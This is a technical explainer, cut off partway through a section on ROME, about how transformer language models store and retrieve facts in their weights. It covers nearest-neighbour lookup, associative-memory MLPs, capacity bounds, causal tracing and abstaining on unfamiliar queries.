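# How language models retrieve facts from their parameters: single-hop questions, nearest-neighbour lookup and when to abstain

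## Facts in the weights and the nearest-neighbour picture

Parametric knowledge is what a language model can state from its weights alone, without a web search or a document in the prompt. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A chatbot with search turned off relies on parametric knowledge when someone asks it for the capital of France or the year Georges Bizet was born.

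One simple account of how a language model retrieves facts is nearest-neighbour lookup, an old procedure from computer science. The model turns the question into a vector, a list of numbers that defines a point in space, and answers with the stored fact closest to that point. If even the closest fact is far away, the model should abstain. This account suggests a practical safeguard against invented answers, but nobody designed language models to work this way, so testing it has to start with what they actually compute.

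### From question to answer

Almost all current language models are transformers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the decoder-only transformer as the standard design in OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, though OpenAI has not disclosed the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5. A decoder-only transformer reads text from left to right and predicts what comes next.

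Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe a transformer's computation as a running sum. Given the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is", the model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector learned in training. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to that token's vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

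Attention and MLP layers produce the updates. Each attention head makes a query vector from the current token and compares it with a key vector from every token up to that point. The better the match, the more of that token's content the head adds to the current hidden state. Attention can therefore move information from "France" to the hidden state at "is". The MLP, or feed-forward, layer works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one weight matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the vector. Attention computes new keys for each prompt, while the two MLP matrices stay fixed after training. Some researchers interpret these matrices as a memory, with keys in one and values in the other.

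After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits of 4 for "Paris", 2 for "Lyon" and 0 for "London", softmax would give them probabilities of 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent. The model picks a token based on these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again. The probabilities add up to 100 per cent whatever the hidden state is, so this step always produces a token. To decline to answer, the model has to generate words such as "I don't know", and it picks those tokens in the same way as the tokens of any other answer.

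### In the weights or in the prompt

The same machinery can answer from text in the prompt. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates parametric memory, which is fixed in the weights, from contextual memory, the temporary states that a model computes from its input. It counts document stores and search indexes as a third kind, external memory. Researchers still disagree over whether to class a retrieved page as external or contextual, but this hardly matters for testing the weights, because a closed-book test withholds both.

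With everyday questions, we often can't tell whether a model took its answer from its weights or from the prompt. In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They made up 1,600 entities with names such as E000000, gave each a five-digit code, and trained the codes into Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, using add-on weights. They could then ask for a code that was in the weights, in the prompt, or in both with different values.

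Whether the model used the stored code or the one in the prompt depended on how it was trained. After training on a single question template, the model could recall a code only when the question used that template, and it never gave the stored code when the prompt contained a different one. After training on 53 templates, with the add-on weights in the MLP layers, the model recalled every code however the question was phrased, but its accuracy at reading codes from the prompt fell to zero. When the prompt conflicted with the stored code, this model got the first digit of the stored code right about 77 per cent of the time and the last digits at close to chance. So an answer given with a document attached is poor evidence of what the weights hold, and good recall from the weights doesn't show that a model will read the document.

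### One fact or several

A simple fact is usually written as a subject, a relation and an object, as in (France, capital, Paris). *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats the relation as a function, so that applying "capital" to France gives Paris. Many real sentences don't fit this format. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) take their facts from Wikipedia text and define a fact more loosely, as a proposition that links a subject to an object in a fixed order. One of their examples is that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. The order matters because a question can ask for either the subject or the object.

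A single-hop question, such as "What is the capital of France?", needs one stored fact. A multi-hop question needs a chain of two or more. For example, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2025), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, ask which two rivers meet at the place where Copsi went to live when he became earl of Northumbria. The answer requires knowing that Copsi went to live in York and that the Ouse and the Foss meet there. York is the bridge entity, the link that the question never names.

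A model can know both facts needed to answer a two-hop question and still fail to answer it. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports tests with questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?", where the friend is one of 100,000 people. For a held-out group, models that could name the friend and give the friend's birthday seldom combined the two facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work which found that, during such failures, the bridge entity (here, the friend) had often appeared in the model's hidden states but later layers did not use it.

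The number of hops also depends on what we assume the model has stored. If the training text contained a sentence placing Copsi's home where the Ouse meets the Foss, one fact would be enough to answer the question. *Layer-Order Inversion* treats it as unsettled whether models break a chained question into steps or store the combined relation directly.

### Lookup by distance

A paint shop performs a nearest-neighbour lookup when it matches a customer's colour chip. The shop's computer stores three numbers that measure the colour of each paint (the key), along with a product name (the value). A scanner measures the same three numbers for the chip (the query). The computer then calculates the distance from the query to every key and returns the name stored with the closest key.

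The procedure tolerates rough input, so a slightly faded chip still leads to the right tin. When it goes wrong, it tends to return a neighbouring shade. It also returns a name when the shop has never stocked the colour, unless someone sets a cut-off distance beyond which the computer returns nothing. Tightening the cut-off means fewer customers go home with the wrong paint, but the shop also turns away some faded chips that it could have matched.

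In the factual case, the key would be a vector standing for "Georges Bizet, year of birth", the value would be 1838, and the query would be the hidden state that the model computes from the user's question.

### A language model with a real table

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built such a table and attached it to a trained transformer without changing the transformer's weights. They called the result a nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM. To build the table, they ran the transformer over its own training text, 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. At every position they saved the transformer's vector for the preceding text as a key and the next word as its value. To predict a new word, the kNN-LM uses the vector for the current text as its query and fetches the 1,024 closest keys. It converts their distances into probabilities with a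 softmax that gives closer keys more weight, then adds up the probabilities of neighbours that have the same next word. It mixes the result with the transformer's own prediction, giving the table a weight of one quarter in the main experiment.

In one test sentence, the model had to predict the word after "Bizet's" in a description of a singer's 1909 operatic debut as Micaela. The transformer alone gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.167. The table gave it 0.624, and mixing the two with a weight of one quarter on the table gives about 0.28. The most influential neighbour was a sentence about Mahler bringing new operas to a theatre, "including Bizet's *Carmen*". Khandelwal and colleagues present this as remembering that Bizet wrote *Carmen*, which is fair, but the neighbour doesn't mention Micaela. A sentence about Leïla, the soprano role in Bizet's *The Pearl Fishers*, might well have retrieved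 the same neighbours and led to the wrong opera.

Across the whole test set, the table lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, from 18.65 to 16.12. A table could also replace further training. A transformer trained on 100 million tokens, with a table built from about 3 billion, reached a perplexity of 13.73, while one trained on all 3 billion without a table reached 15.17. However, the kNN-LM has no distance cut-off. Its formula depends only on the differences between the neighbours' distances, so uniformly distant neighbours yield a full set of probabilities just as close ones do.

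Khandelwal and colleagues thought the table most useful for rare patterns, including factual knowledge, but their evidence came from reading cases chosen because the table had clearly beaten the transformer. In *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) compared performance across token frequencies, using GPT-2 XL. They found that the table did worse than the model on tokens that occurred in it fewer than about 100,000 times, and much worse below 1,000. The search failed to return most rare target tokens because their keys were scattered among those of other tokens. Overall perplexity still improved because of gains on common tokens. Many of the names people ask about are rare, so this result is evidence against the hope that literal lookup will fix factual recall.

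Nearest-neighbour lookup has a different weakness on reasoning tasks. Geng and colleagues attached tables to three models of seven to eight billion parameters. The tables mostly helped or made little difference when the task was to classify a text by sentiment or topic. They brought almost no gain, and often a small loss, on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, although one of the tables contained Wikipedia text. The researchers then made sure that the correct answer was always among the neighbours. Scores for Llama-3-8B roughly doubled, from 24 to 46 on Natural Questions and from 25 to 50 on HotpotQA, but the model still missed about half of the marks, so bad retrieval was not the whole explanation.

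For the question about Copsi, for example, the search found a sentence about York and its rivers, but it also found one about a publisher named Two Rivers Press, whose next word was "founded". In the final mixture, "founded" had a probability of 0.08 and "Ouse" 0.03. The search retrieved the publisher sentence because it was close to the query, and it did contain the right words, but it was about the wrong subject. The method has no step that works out which neighbour is relevant. Geng and colleagues add that their tables stopped at 610 million tokens and that larger models might behave differently.

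An ordinary language model has no such table. Khandelwal and colleagues tested whether weights could take its place by training a transformer without dropout, a technique that discourages memorising by randomly disabling parts of a network during training. The new model learned to predict its entire training text perfectly, but mixing its predictions into the original model's improved perplexity by only 0.1, against 1.9 for the table. At least in this small transformer, memorising the text in the weights helped much less than storing it in a table, so a successful kNN-LM is weak evidence that ordinary models retrieve facts by lookup.

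### Three claims about ordinary models

People who apply the nearest-neighbour picture to ordinary models make three claims, and any of them could hold without the others.

The most basic claim is that recall from the weights works as nearest-neighbour lookup. In Liang and colleagues' geometric version, each learned fact has its own region of hidden-state space, called an attractor basin, and hidden states that come near it move towards its centre. If this is right, people who rely on a model can expect certain kinds of error. Rewording a question should do no harm as long as the new wording lands in the same region, and wrong answers should tend to be mix-ups between similar facts, such as two brothers' birth years. An error could occur because the fact is missing or because the query lands in the wrong place. Calderon and colleagues point out that an accuracy score cannot distinguish these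 causes. If a model fails to name the band that made its debut at the Boardwalk, it may never have stored the fact or may be unable to reach it, and the remedies differ.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) notes that single-hop questions require no step-by-step logical decomposition, and people also commonly assume that such questions isolate memory from reasoning. Test designers rely on a similar idea. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a set of questions that each target exactly one fact, to check what models recall from training without web search. Someone who chooses a model by such a score treats it as a measure of what the model has stored. If the score also reflects how well the model works its way to an answer, a low score need not mean that the facts are absent, and a user might do better to change the model's settings than to change models.

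The most directly practical claim is that a model can use distance to determine when to abstain. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) states the underlying requirement that a memory be able to represent absence, so that a weak trace leads to "unknown" rather than an invented value. Liang and colleagues propose checking the margin, which is the distance from a query's hidden state to the nearest stored-fact centre. A user who reads "1838" can't tell from the digits whether the model recalled the date or made it up, and softmax can assign it a high probability in either case. A reliable distance signal would let software flag the invented date or let the model decline to give one. Someone would still have to choose the cut-off, and a strict one would suppress correct answers along with false ones.

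## How a weight matrix can store and return facts

An ordinary language model has no table of facts to search. To retrieve facts by nearest-neighbour lookup, it has to get the same result as a search by multiplying a hidden state by fixed weight matrices. A single matrix can do this for a handful of facts, and we can work out how it succeeds and where it fails with a little arithmetic.

### Adding facts together

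A weight matrix can store each fact as the outer product of a value vector v and a key vector k. This product, written vkᵀ, is a matrix whose entry in row *a* and column *b* is the *a*th number of v times the *b*th number of k. Multiplying it by a query vector q gives v(k·q), where k·q is the dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. So the matrix returns the value vector, scaled by how well the query matches the key.

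To store several facts in one matrix, we add up their outer products:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

A query then returns

Wq = v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … + vₙ(kₙ·q)

Researchers call such a matrix an associative memory or a Hebbian memory. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, by Garcia, Liu and colleagues, describes its output as a sum of the stored values, each weighted by the similarity of its key to the query. Multiplying the matrix by a query involves no search, and every stored fact contributes to every output. To get a single answer, we take the dot product of the output with each candidate value and pick the one with the highest score, much as a transformer scores its vocabulary in its last step.

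The squared distance between q and k is ‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − 2(q·k), where ‖q‖ is the length of q. If q and every key have length 1, this becomes 2 − 2(q·k), so the key with the largest dot product is also the nearest key. The memory therefore gives the most weight to the value that a nearest-neighbour search would return.

### A stored query and an unstored one

Suppose two facts have keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and values v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), all vectors of length 1. Adding their outer products gives a matrix W with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). With these values, the first number of any output is the score for v₁ and the second is the score for v₂.

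The query k₁ returns (1, 0.6). v₁ correctly gets the highest score, but v₂ also gets a sizeable score because k₂ overlaps with k₁. This unwanted contribution is called interference or cross-talk.

Now try the query (0.28, −0.96), which also has length 1 but belongs to neither fact. It lies 1.2 from k₁ and 1.79 from k₂, while the two keys are only 0.89 apart. The output is (0.28, −0.6), so the memory picks v₁ again. Softmax turns the scores into these probabilities:

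| Query | Distance to nearest key | Output Wq | Probability of v₁ | Probability of v₁ with scores multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), stored | 0 | (1, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.982 |
| (0.28, −0.96), not stored | 1.2 | (0.28, −0.6) | 0.71 | 0.9998 |

The unstored query gets the more confident answer because softmax depends only on the difference between the two scores, which is 0.4 for the stored query and 0.88 for the unstored one. For vectors of length 1, that difference is half the gap between the query's squared distances to the two keys, so confidence depends on how much closer the query is to one key than to the other. A query that is far from both keys can still be much closer to one of them and get a confident answer.

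The top score is 1 for the stored query and 0.28 for the unstored one, so the scores distinguish the two queries before softmax discards that information. If the vocabulary also had an "I don't know" entry with a fixed score of 0.5, the stored query would still return v₁, while the unstored one would return "I don't know". In this example, the fixed score is equivalent to a cut-off distance of 1. A matrix memory can therefore abstain based on distance, but only if it is given a cut-off.

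### When the nearest key loses

The key with the largest dot product is reliably the nearest key only when all keys have the same length. For example, the query (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with an identical key and 2 with the key (2, 1). The longer key scores higher than the exact match, even though it is 1.41 away from the query.

Unequal lengths cause problems among the values too. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two values that point in the same direction, one twice as long as the other. A memory that outputs the short value exactly will select the long one, which has the higher dot product with that output. To select the short value, the memory has to output a vector pointing the opposite way.

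Even when all keys have the same length, the memory can give a different answer from a nearest-neighbour search if keys are correlated and several facts share a value. If we add a third fact to the worked example, with key (0.6, −0.8) and the same value as the second fact, v₂, the query k₁ returns (1, 1.2). The two partial matches give v₂ a total weight of 1.2, which exceeds the weight of 1 that the exact match gives v₁, so the memory's answer is v₂. A nearest-neighbour search would find k₁ at distance zero and return v₁. In the same way, a birth year shared by two similar composers might displace that of a third.

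### Sharpening the matches

One remedy is to give the best match more weight relative to the others before adding up the values. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) does this in a modern version of the Hopfield network, an associative memory from 1982. The network multiplies each dot product by a constant, β, and applies softmax to get the weights. As β grows, the weight of the best match approaches 1, so for keys of equal length the network approaches exact nearest-neighbour lookup.

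In the three-fact example, the wrong answer, v₂, still gets a total weight of 0.57 when β is 1. When β is 10, the right answer gets 0.96. The sharpening only helps if it comes before the addition. If we add the values first and then multiply the final scores by ten, v₂ gets a probability of 0.88, so the multiplication only makes the wrong answer more likely.

Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the retrieval error shrinks exponentially as keys become better separated. They define a key's separation as its dot product with itself minus its highest dot product with any other key. For k₁ and k₂, this is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If some keys are too similar to separate, the network can settle on an average of them, called a metastable state. With a β of 1, the query k₁ in the two-fact example returns a blend of about 60 per cent k₁ and 40 per cent k₂.

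The network also has an energy, a quantity that falls with each update until the network settles. For keys and queries of length 1, the energy approaches half the squared distance between the query and the nearest key as β grows. In the worked example, this limit is 0 for the stored query and 0.72 for the unstored one. The energy therefore distinguishes the two queries, even though increasing β pushes the softmax weight of the best match towards 1 for both.

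Ramsauer and colleagues show that this retrieval rule is the same formula as transformer attention. Attention computes its keys from the prompt, so the equivalence explains how a model might look up a fact in a document it has just read, but it doesn't show that the model looks up facts in its weights the same way. The network's large capacity doesn't apply to a weight matrix either. The number of random patterns the network can hold grows exponentially with the length of the vectors, but it stores each pattern as a separate vector, so every new pattern takes up more space.

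### MLP layers as keys and values

To store facts in its weights, a model needs a fixed memory, and the MLP layers are the obvious candidates. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) write the layer as f(xKᵀ)V, where x is the hidden state and the rows of K and V are the keys and values, respectively. The function f, which often replaces negative numbers with zero, turns the matches between x and the keys into weights for the values. A softmax memory does the same calculation, except that its weights must add up to 1.

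That difference matters for unfamiliar queries because softmax weights always sum to one, whereas an MLP layer can give every value a weight of zero. The layer usually also adds learned constants called biases, as shown in the formula in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A negative bias on the keys works as a cut-off. If we subtract 0.5 from each match in the two-fact example and replace negative results with zero, the stored query gives (0.5, 0.1) and the unstored one gives (0, 0). The model would still produce a token, but this layer would have added nothing in favour of v₁.

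Geva and colleagues studied which text activates the keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, with 4,096 keys per layer. They sampled 160 keys across the layers and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students in language processing found at least one recurring pattern in the passages for every key. In the lower layers, the passages often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes", and in the upper layers they tended to share a topic, such as television shows.

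The values matched the keys less closely. The researchers converted each value into a prediction of the next word and compared it with the word that followed the passage that activated the key most strongly. The two almost never agreed in the lower layers, but agreement rose to 3.5 per cent in the upper layers, which is low but far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance.

These keys stand for broad patterns, and a typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the keys in a layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every value in it. The exceptions often involved common words such as "the", or very short inputs. It is therefore unlikely that "Georges Bizet, year of birth" has a row of its own.

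The lookup account can still fit this result if we treat the whole pattern of activity across the hidden layer as the key. The second matrix, V, can then work like W in the worked example. Each fact is spread over many rows, and each row helps to store many facts.

### How many facts fit

A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns can hold only 1,000 facts if their keys are all perpendicular, which prevents interference. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that it can hold far more if the keys are random and overlap slightly. For vectors of length *d*, the number of facts then grows almost in proportion to *d*², the number of parameters in the matrix.

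This works because small errors partly cancel. The dot product of two random unit vectors typically has a magnitude of about 1/√*d* and is negative as often as positive. An unrelated fact changes an answer's score by two such dot products multiplied together, one between keys and one between values, so its effect is about 1/*d*. Because the signs vary, the combined noise from N facts is about √N/*d*. The right answer has a score of about 1, so it scores highest as long as N is well below *d*².

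This argument holds only if every fact has a different answer, but many people share a birth year or nationality. If many facts share an answer that is wrong for the question being asked, their values match that answer exactly, and only the product between the keys keeps their effect small. Nichani and colleagues note that the capacity of the single matrix can then fall from about *d*² to *d*.

An MLP can do better by suppressing weak matches. Nichani and colleagues give it a random first matrix and choose the second so that the layer approximately raises each dot product to a power. At the fifth power, an exact match stays at 1, while a dot product of 0.6 shrinks to 0.08. The number of facts the MLP can store again grows almost in proportion to its number of parameters.

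No method can do much better for arbitrary facts. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues explain why with a counting argument in *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*. A thousand questions with 1,024 possible answers each have 1,024¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of answers, and specifying one combination takes 10,000 bits. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, F facts with F possible answers each need a number of parameters proportional to F log F. The argument assumes the facts have no pattern, so a model that exploits regularities among them may need fewer parameters.

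"Almost in proportion" allows for logarithmic factors, which can be huge. Dugan and colleagues put the proven bound for Nichani and colleagues' MLP at F log¹² F parameters, which is log¹¹ F times the minimum. For a million facts, the natural logarithm is about 14 and its eleventh power is more than a trillion, so the proof gives no useful estimate for a real model. The experiments are more informative. When Nichani and colleagues trained small memories, the number of parameters needed grew only as F log F.

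### A layer that learns the relation first

Nichani and colleagues also built a complete transformer layer that answers factual questions. Their prompts contain a subject token and a relation token among random noise tokens. Attention picks out the two tokens and adds their vectors, and the MLP uses the sum as its key. The layer can also store the facts in its attention matrices. In that version, "France" retrieves a blend of all the answers about France and "capital" a blend of all the capitals, and Paris scores highest because it is in both.

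Adding subject and relation vectors makes overlapping keys unavoidable. If the token vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the key for (France, capital) has a cosine (the dot product after rescaling both vectors to length 1) of 0.5 with the keys for (France, president) and (Italy, capital). This is close to the overlap of 0.6 in the worked example. If an error occurs, the most likely wrong answers belong to the same subject or the same relation.

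Training can produce such errors for another reason. Nichani and colleagues analysed a simplified attention layer and proved that, when subjects far outnumber relations, it learns the relations first, so for a while its predictions depend only on the relation. When asked for the capital of France, it spreads its probability over the capitals of all the countries in its training data. The researchers call this a hallucination stage because the model gives a plausible answer that is usually wrong.

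The stage also appeared in a run with 16 subjects, four relations and up to eight possible answers per relation. The proof would have required at least 128 subjects, so the effect seems to occur more broadly than the theorem guarantees. It also appeared with ordinary softmax attention. With further training, the simplified layer learned the subjects too, and its error fell to zero.

The layer isn't using the subject at all at this stage, so it would be wrong to explain the error as a nearest-neighbour lookup that matched France to a similar country. The probability is spread over several answers, so a developer could detect this kind of error from the output probabilities. Those probabilities would not reveal the confident error on the unstored query in the worked example.

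### Building an MLP without training

Researchers at Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory and their collaborators (Dugan et al.) have since designed MLPs that need far fewer parameters. They observe that an MLP only has to output a vector that ranks the right value first, rather than the value itself. For each value, they calculate the direction that best separates it from the other values. They compress these directions into short codes with a random projection, then solve a system of linear equations for weights that turn each key into its code. A final matrix expands the code into the output vector.

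This design reaches the F log F minimum when the values are evenly spread. In experiments it needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the MLP of Nichani and colleagues. Crowded values need more parameters. Dugan and colleagues quantify the crowding with decodability, which measures how well the best outputs separate each value from the rest. Halving decodability quadruples the number of parameters their design needs. Decodability also accounted for more than 97 per cent of the variation in the size of MLP needed, both for their design and for MLPs trained in the usual way, which suggests that trained MLPs are subject to the same geometric limit.

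In *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), Garcia, Liu and colleagues found a simpler method that uses the outer-product memory directly. Two random matrices each transform the key, and multiplying their outputs entry by entry gives a longer vector, which becomes the new key. The last matrix is a sum of outer products, like W. In effect, the memory weights each value by the square of the original dot product, so the interference in the worked example falls from 0.6 to 0.36.

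To work out the capacity, the researchers calculate by how much the right answer's score beats that of any rival. They call this lead the decoding margin; it is a difference between scores, unlike the distance that Liang and colleagues call the margin. The lead equals a signal from the fact itself plus cross-talk from all the others, which may count against it. For evenly spread vectors of length *d* and an MLP with *m* hidden units, it is at least

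1 − C√(F log F / *md*)

where C is a constant. The right answer wins if this is above zero, so *md*, and with it the number of parameters, has to grow as F log F. A refined version, which fits its weights to the particular keys and values, needed between 10 and 104 times fewer parameters than the MLP of Nichani and colleagues. It still needed 6 to 10 times more than a trained MLP.

This MLP stores facts efficiently, but it isn't a nearest-neighbour lookup. Squaring removes the minus sign, so a dot product of −0.6 counts as much as one of 0.6. For the earlier unstored query (0.28, −0.96), exact squares give v₁ a score of 0.08 and v₂ a score of 0.36, so the memory picks the value of the key that is farther away. The capacity formula covers exact keys and, in an extended form, slightly inaccurate ones, but it doesn't restrict what the memory returns for any other query.

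### Using the memory inside a transformer

In a transformer, the MLP rarely receives an exact key, because attention mixes in traces of other tokens. Garcia and colleagues tested fact-storing MLPs alone and inside a small transformer. An MLP alone returned every fact as soon as its smallest lead was above zero, but the transformer became accurate only once that lead was well above zero. More irrelevant tokens in the prompt made the query less accurate.

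The tolerable error shrinks as the memory stores more facts. According to the formula in the group's post, it is proportional to √(*d* / (F log F)), so storing four times as many facts in vectors of the same length reduces it to less than half. The weights could therefore store a fact and return it for its exact key, but fail to return it when a question produces a slightly different key.

Getting a transformer to use a ready-made memory also took special measures. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues report that they removed the connections that let information bypass the MLP and froze part of the attention layer so that it could not memorise the facts itself. To increase capacity, they spaced out crowded values, which cut the parameters needed by a factor of up to 32. But small changes in the query then caused larger changes in the output, and the memory became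 harder for transformers to use.

Once a transformer relies on such a block, researchers can change its facts by replacing the block. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on artificial sentences about books and their authors, with a fixed fact-storing MLP in place. They then trained a new MLP with different authors for some of the books and swapped it in without changing the rest of the transformer. Their score combines success on the changed facts, the unchanged facts and reworded prompts. With 10 per cent of the facts changed, the swap scored 0.999 out of 1 and raised perplexity on the rest of the text by only 2 per cent. AlphaEdit, the best of the methods that adjust existing weights, scored 0.550.

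This result shows that facts can be stored in a replaceable part of a transformer when the transformer has learned to use that part. Swapping the block also requires a complete list of the facts in the old one, because the new block must store the unchanged facts too. Nobody has such a list for a pretrained language model, which may also spread its facts over dozens of layers.

### From constructed layers to trained ones

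A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Nichani and colleagues point out that a single step of gradient descent, the standard training method, on a simple objective produces exactly the sum of outer products in W. But trained MLPs need several times fewer parameters than the best construction by Garcia and colleagues, so they must store facts in a different, more efficient way.

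Garcia and colleagues also prove that, under a mild technical condition, any MLP is exactly equivalent to a Hebbian memory. The proof takes a set of inputs and the MLP's outputs for them, treats these pairs as the stored facts, and corrects for overlap between the keys. This works just as well for an untrained MLP with random weights, so the equivalence is no evidence that trained MLPs retrieve facts.

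*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that any linear layer trained by gradient descent amounts to a key-value memory of its training examples. Each training step adds an outer product to the weights. The key is the layer's input, and the value is a correction to the layer's output at that step. A layer might receive thousands of small corrections for grammar, topic and style for every one that helps it produce 1838.

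Stronger evidence comes from comparing a constructed matrix with a trained one. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, using a one-layer transformer and an artificial task called latent concept association. Each token stands for a list of yes-or-no features, and most tokens in the prompt share many features with the answer. Similarly, "France" and "capital" together point to "Paris", although neither word is close to it on its own. Attention combines information from the tokens, and a matrix in the attention layer maps the combination to the answer.

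The researchers wrote down an outer-product formula for that matrix. When they replaced the trained matrix with the one from the formula, accuracy did not fall significantly. At least in this small model, training had produced a matrix that works like the constructed memory.

A memory that adds up clues should be easy to mislead with irrelevant ones, and Jiang and colleagues found this in several real language models. GPT-2 correctly completed a sentence about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, but it answered "Chicago" after they told it that the tower is not in Chicago. They then added an instruction not to think of a particular wrong answer to 21,919 prompts. The models became more likely to prefer that answer, and repeating the instruction strengthened the effect.

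The models were small by current standards, and misleading the largest, LLaMA-2-7B, in the Eiffel Tower example took a more elaborate prompt. Copying from the prompt could explain part of the effect. But words only related to the wrong answer also misled the models, such as "France" when the wrong answer was "French", which fits a memory that responds to similarity.

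## How trained models find the answer

A constructed memory shows how weights could store facts. To find out how a trained model retrieves them, researchers add noise to its hidden states, cut connections between tokens or overwrite weights, then check whether the answer changes. Most of the groundwork was done between 2021 and 2023 on models such as GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), which are small and old by today's standards. Researchers studying newer models have kept the outline of that early account but disputed many of its details.

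### From "Beats Music" to "Apple"

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) outlines most of how trained models find an answer. Its example is the unfinished sentence "Beats Music is owned by", where the next token should be "Apple".

First, attention in the lowest layers combines the tokens of "Beats Music" in the hidden state at "Music", the last token of the subject. Early and middle MLP layers then add information about Beats Music to that hidden state. The hidden state at "Music" can't depend on the later words "is owned by", so much of what the MLP layers add is unrelated to ownership. Meanwhile, information about the relation reaches the hidden state at "by", the last token of the prompt. In later layers, attention heads at "by" use that information to extract "Apple" from the subject's hidden state.

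The MLP layers in these trained models look up the subject alone and return several facts about it, and the model then selects one. By contrast, in the layer that Nichani and colleagues constructed, attention first adds the subject and relation together, and the MLP then looks up the pair.

### Knowledge neurons

The earliest of these studies, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), looked for facts in individual neurons, the entries of an MLP layer's inner vector. It introduced a method that scores each neuron by how much it contributes to the right answer in a fill-in-the-blank sentence. Amplifying the top-scoring neurons for a fact made the model express it more strongly, and suppressing them had the opposite effect. The tests covered only single-word answers.

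*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) applied a version of the method to three models of seven to eight billion parameters. The researchers found the neurons for both facts behind a two-hop question and set them to zero. This turned 77 per cent of Mistral-7B's correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 9 per cent when they zeroed the same number of random neurons. For LLaMA3-8B the figures were 92 and 4 per cent. The difference was smaller in LLaMA2-7B, at 64 and 26 per cent.

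These neurons affect the answer. But the method selects them because they raise its probability, so silencing them should be expected to lower it. The result doesn't show that they alone store the fact.

### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses a method called causal tracing to look for whole hidden states that carry a fact. The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the researchers save every hidden state. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so "Seattle" is usually no longer the model's answer. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one hidden state to its saved value. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that hidden state carried information the model needed.

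Across 1,000 statements, noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability for the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the hidden state at the last subject token in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

In a further test, they restored a hidden state in a low layer but kept the MLP outputs of later layers at that token fixed at their noisy values. The restored state then had almost no effect, which suggests that low layers contribute to the answer by producing the input for a lookup in the MLP layers above them.

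Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers take in a subject and output its properties, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any one of these layers could store any given fact.

### Rewriting a fact

If an MLP layer is an associative memory, changing one stored value should change one fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which rewrites the second matrix of a single MLP layer. The key **k** is the layer's inner vector at the last subject token, averaged over 50 short random openings. To find the new value, they search for an output vector that makes the model give the new answer. They then add one outer product to the matrix:

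W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Λ is proportional to the desired output minus the current one. C is the sum of each stored key's outer product with itself, estimated from Wikipedia text.

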